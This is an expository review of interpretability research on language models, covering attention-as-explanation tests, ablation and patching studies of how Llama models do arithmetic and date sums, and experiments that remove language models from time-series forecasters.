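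Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. If a model gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, erasing the first and rescaling the others gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Without rescaling, the weighted sum of the hidden states would shrink towards zero in a way the model never encountered in training. They found that changing the weights often had little effect on the output.

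Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to take the whole model into account. Changing the weights of a finished model does not show that training could have produced those weights. They proposed four tests, again for recurrent networks:

- Compare the model with one that spreads its attention evenly. If the even version does as well, the task does not need attention, and is a poor place to test whether attention explains anything.
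- Train the model from several random starting points to see how much its attention varies anyway.
- Freeze the attention weights and test how useful they are in a simple diagnostic model.
- Train an entire model to give the same outputs with different attention, instead of altering the weights afterwards.

Some alternative weights gave the same outputs, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless for explanation.

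*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to rank input tokens by importance should use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions will probably continue, and repeats the warning that changing the weights without retraining the model can bias a test.

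The original results apply only partly to transformers. In Jain and Wallace's networks, everything the classifier received passed through one set of attention weights. A transformer layer has many heads and adds their output to the vector that came in, so information can reach the model's output by other routes. Changing one head's weights may have no effect because another head supplies the same information. Attention sinks also complicate these tests. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to a sink, erasing the sink and rescaling multiplies every other weight by ten, which puts the model in an unusual state.

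These tests are still useful on non-language tasks, and some attention patterns pass them. One head in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B gives 98% of its attention from the equals sign to A, the first number in `A+B+C=`. When Khan and colleagues blocked only this attention, accuracy fell from 100% to 10.1%, whereas blocking the same head's attention to B or C had no effect. The model therefore does use this head to fetch A, as one would infer from its attention map.

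### Addition by many narrow rules

In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) ablated each of the 1,024 attention heads in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and measured accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems. Only three ablations lowered overall accuracy by 10 points or more. One of these cut accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, and another cut accuracy on division from 51.4% to 13.8%.

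Yu and Ananiadou suggest that such heads store memorised one-digit facts such as 5 + 2 = 7, because ablating the addition head did similar damage whether or not a problem involved a carry. But ablating a head that only fetches one of the numbers would also do similar damage in both cases, because the model needs the numbers either way. Khan and colleagues' experiments show that heads that fetch numbers exist in Llama-3-8B, though this is not the model Yu and Ananiadou studied.

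In arithmetic, the calculation seems to take place mainly in the MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues patched components in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning any of them on arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from the middle layers onwards promote the answer. A linear probe could decode the answer with high accuracy only at that position, from layer 16 onwards.

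They tested this set of components, or *circuit*, by replacing the outputs of all others with their averages. The circuit's *faithfulness* was 0.96 on average. They describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but it is not an accuracy. It comes from *NL*, the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token:

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)}$$

*M* is the whole model, *c* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose *NL*(∅) is 0.5 and the circuit gives the correct answer a score of 19 and a wrong answer a score of 20. Then *NL*(*c*) is 0.95 and faithfulness is 0.90, even though the circuit's answer is wrong.

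Within each of these MLPs, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when a number lies in some interval, or when the result has a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules *heuristics* and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

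Such rules can combine to produce the right answer without any single neuron doing the subtraction. In an invented example, `226-68=`, one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of even results, a third raises those of results that end in 8, and a fourth raises those of results from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all four rules, so it gets the highest total score.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the description with two ablations. An automated procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one type of heuristic. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. They then removed neurons whose heuristics should apply to each problem. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons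 whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons with applicable heuristics per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

The ablations by problem are more convincing because the researchers predicted which neurons would matter from the numbers in each problem alone. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types of heuristic still reflect patterns that people recognise. They also studied only models that store several digits in one token. A model that receives each digit separately could more easily add column by column.

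Sun and colleagues also argue against a single general procedure. They patched attention heads in Gemma-2-2b on 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits per number. The heads that mattered differed between problems with numbers of equal length, problems with one single-digit number, and all other problems. However, they patched only attention heads because they thought MLPs mainly retrieve facts, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that the MLPs had larger effects. The model may therefore route digits differently depending on the lengths of the numbers, while its MLPs combine them in the same way.

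### Months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used interventions to show that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 into February. Its hidden states suggest a different procedure, moving six steps along a circle, because they represent the months at their own token positions as points on a circle. The model represents weekdays and hours in the same way.

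The researchers patched only part of a hidden state. If *h<sub>o</sub>* is the original state, *h<sub>c</sub>* the state from the other prompt, and the columns of *R* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, the new state is

$$h=h_o+R\,(R^{\top}h_c-R^{\top}h_o)$$

Copying only part of a hidden state from one prompt into another can distinguish between quantities stored at the same position. For example, when copying from `1+5=` into `3+4=`, the part that contains the second number should give 3 + 5 = 8, while the part that contains the sum should give 6. The researchers trained *R*, which picks out the part to copy, to produce these expected answers, using 1 to 16 directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

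Just before the MLP of layer 18, interventions at the last token could exchange the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% success. Just after it, success in exchanging the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and exchanging the result began to work. Results were similar for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours, so the model seems to combine the two quantities in the same place for all four tasks.

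Patching between tasks is a stronger test, because training *R* to produce a certain answer could itself create an effect. Copying the result from `6+8=` into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers normal questions about months. Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, should give 14 rather than 2. The model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. The patch often produced the correct sum even when the model had answered the question about months wrongly, as with 30 for "twenty months after October".

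Feucht and colleagues then identified the form of the sum. For a period *T*, they trained two linear probes on ordinary addition to predict

$$\sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

These values give the sum's angle on a circle with *T* steps. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, but not for periods of 7 (days of the week) or 12 (months). With a period of 10, the sums 4, 14 and 24 share an angle of 144°. A period of 20 separates 14, at 252°, from 4 and 24, which are both at 72°. Several periods together therefore identify the number.

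Steering along these directions changed the answers on all tasks, although the probes were trained only on ordinary addition. For "four months after March", changing the angles from those of 7 to those of 6 should turn July into June. The intervention worked well only when the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. They accept that these features alone may not fully determine the answer. Because the enlarged circles produce unusual hidden states, steering is weaker evidence than the patches that the model normally uses these features.

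Ablating 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the others lowered it only to 86%. Probes at the last token did not reliably find a circle of months, weekdays or hours until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. The model does not add by moving around this circle, even though the circle is real and easy to decode.

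The findings of Feucht and colleagues are compatible with the bag of heuristics. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and others respond to its remainder after division by 5 or 10, much like the remainder rules of Nikankin and colleagues. Feucht and colleagues also show that neurons with the same period work together, and that their outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct angle. The choice between calling this a collection of rules and calling it an algorithm is partly a matter of description. The findings cover only one model and questions that involve addition, and they do not show how the model converts 14 into February.

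### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons solve an arithmetic problem when it is written as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. They ranked neurons separately for each format in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

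Removing these shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the faithfulness for addition and subtraction. Because all attention heads and the first 16 layers stayed intact, this shows that the formats share the last part of the calculation, but it doesn't show that the model reads the formats in the same way.

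They also examined problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the model uses the same circuit in both formats but activates it differently when it fails.

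The experiment does not fully support the conclusion. The shared neurons raise the scores of particular answers, and the successful run had already found the correct one. Copying their activations from that run may therefore insert the answer without repairing the calculation that failed. Copying activations from a successful run on a different problem helps to distinguish inserting an answer from repairing the calculation. If the model then gives that other problem's answer, the copied neurons carry the answer, and a 97% success rate is to be expected.

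The neurons' roles were also less uniform than the study's title might suggest. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, with the share ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. Exact agreement is a strict standard because one neuron can have several types. For example, a neuron classed as both a remainder and a range rule for symbols, but only as a remainder rule for code, fails the exact match even though its overlap is one half. The average overlap between pairs of formats was 0.75.

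### The stepwise reading of BERT

These mechanisms differ from the procedure that Ballout and colleagues inferred from attention maps, in which layer 10 of BERT picks out the answers to the inner lists before the answer to the outer one. Within a single addition, many of Llama's neurons each narrow down the result, most of them at the same position, so Llama does not seem to work through digits and carries as a person would. The process still has some order, since heads first bring the numbers together, MLPs then combine them, and with months a conversion follows.

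The comparison cannot refute the interpretation of BERT, because the models, their training and the tasks all differ. A nested list also requires intermediate results in a way that a single addition does not. Patching could test the interpretation directly, using `MAX(2, MIN(7, 9), 4)`, which gives 7, and `MAX(2, MIN(8, 9), 4)`, which gives 8. If copying the layer-10 state at the 8 into the position of the 7 changes the answer to 8, later layers use that position. If copying the state at MIN has this effect instead, the model stores the result at the operator, and the bright digit in the map is misleading.

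### An answer that is readable but unnecessary

Khan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language-model agents could explain a circuit that Mamidanna and colleagues had found for sums of three numbers, so they first established the components' roles by hand. They deliberately included components that seem to contain the answer but may not matter. They applied the logit lens to each component's output alone to see what it writes, and checked whether the correct sum ranked among the top tokens. For attention heads, they also recorded which tokens the equals sign attends to.

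| Component | What an analyst can read from it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | 98% of attention on A | 19.2% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 88% of attention on B | 37.4% |
| Layer 20, MLP | Answer in the top 5 for 5.1% of sums | 73.7% |
| Layer 26, head 3 | Answer in the top 3 for 39.4% of sums | 100% |
| Layer 28, head 18 | Answer in the top 3 for 45.5% of sums | 100% |
| Layer 29, MLP | Answer in the top 5 for 39.4% of sums | 100% |
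| Layer 31, MLP | Answer in the top 5 for 56.6% of sums | 99.0% |

Head 3 of layer 26 is the clearest case. Its output contains information about the sum, with a top-3 rate of 0.394 among more than 100,000 possible tokens. Yet the head gives 58.7% of its attention to the start token and only 2.7% to the three numbers together, and removing it left accuracy at 1.000.

The start token cannot be the source of the answer. Tokens in Llama cannot attend to later tokens, so the state at the start of the prompt is the same for every sum. The information must come from the other 41% of the head's attention, most of which goes to symbols such as the equals sign. By layer 26, the equals sign's state already contains the answer, and the head may be copying some of it back to the same position.

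Logit-lens rankings also do not measure how much a component contributes. A head that raises the scores of three tokens by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 produces the same ranking as one that raises them by 3, 2 and 1. If the correct sum leads by 5 points and a head contributes 0.5 of that lead, removing the head reduces the lead to 4.5 but does not change the answer. A high top-3 rate therefore shows that an analyst can decode the answer from the head's output in isolation, but testing whether the rest of the model depends on that output requires ablation.

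An accuracy of 1.000 after removal shows that the model does not depend on this head alone for its answers to these sums. The head could still slightly increase the model's confidence, or another component could replace it when it is removed, as with the backup heads for C. With no errors in 99 sums, the true error rate after removal could also be as high as 3%.

By contrast, the correct sum rarely ranks among the top tokens in the output of the layer 20 MLP, but removing this MLP lowers accuracy by 26 points. An analyst who selected components by how well they reveal the answer would keep the unnecessary head and discard this MLP. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the agents in the study, often made this kind of mistake and described 7 of the 10 components wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 correctly and got none entirely wrong.

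### Forecasting without the language model

Researchers can also remove a whole language model from a larger system. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, did this with OneFitsAll and CALF, which use GPT-2, and Time-LLM, which uses Llama. Each forecaster has an encoder that converts a time series into vectors, a mostly frozen language model that processes them, and an output layer that makes the forecast. Qiu and colleagues later pruned OneFitsAll and CALF, among other forecasters.

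Tan and colleagues passed the encoder's vectors straight to the output layer, or replaced the language model with one untrained attention layer or one untrained transformer block. They then trained each version on the forecasting data. The table gives the mean absolute error (lower is better) for some of the 13 datasets.

| Forecaster and dataset | With language model | Removed | One attention layer | One transformer block |
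|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM, electrical transformers | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.437 | 0.439 |
| Time-LLM, weather | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| CALF, road traffic | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.275 | 0.271 |
| OneFitsAll, weather | 0.254 | 0.272 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| OneFitsAll, electricity use | 0.262 | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

Each forecaster had 26 comparisons, with two error measures per dataset. Time-LLM lost to at least one simpler version in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. The simpler versions also cut training and inference time by up to three orders of magnitude.

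Each forecaster competes against three alternatives at once, so if all four versions were equally good and ranked at random, one of the alternatives would come first in 75% of comparisons, or 19.5 of 26. The 19 for OneFitsAll is therefore about what one would expect if the language model neither helped nor hurt. The 26 for Time-LLM is well above chance, but Tan and colleagues' copy of Time-LLM had a higher absolute error than its developers had published on seven of the eight standard datasets. Compared with the published errors, the best simpler version's error is lower on three datasets, higher on three and equal on two.

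The results still count against a clear benefit from the pretrained language model. On the weather data, removing GPT-2 from OneFitsAll raised the error from 0.254 to 0.272, but a single attention layer trained from scratch on the series brought it back to 0.256. The forecaster needed some way to combine information across the series, but this didn't have to be a pretrained language model. Tan and colleagues also replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and found no effect on performance. The language models showed no advantage with only 10% of the training data either.

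Later work has qualified these results without overturning them. Qiu and colleagues' pruning experiments in 2025 suggest that GPT-2 forecasters need only a few of their layers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed. It warns that removing the language model does not isolate the value of pretraining if the encoder, the normalisation or the amount of tuning also changes. Tan and colleagues kept the other parts of each forecaster, but their replacements for the mostly frozen language models were smaller and fully trainable. The comparison with random weights comes closer to isolating the value of pretraining.

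A version of OneFitsAll without GPT-2 forecasts electricity use slightly better than the full model. If an attention map from the full model's GPT-2 layers has a bright column at a sudden peak in electricity use, the model may well use that attention, but the column cannot show that good forecasts require it, let alone that they require something GPT-2 learned from text.

Tan and colleagues removed the language model and retrained the remaining parts, which tests whether the task needs the language model. Because retraining lets those parts adapt, a different test is needed to show whether the finished forecaster uses the peak that appears as a bright column in its attention map. An analyst would block attention to the peak without retraining, then compare how much the forecasts worsen with the effect of blocking an equally distant, ordinary stretch of the series.
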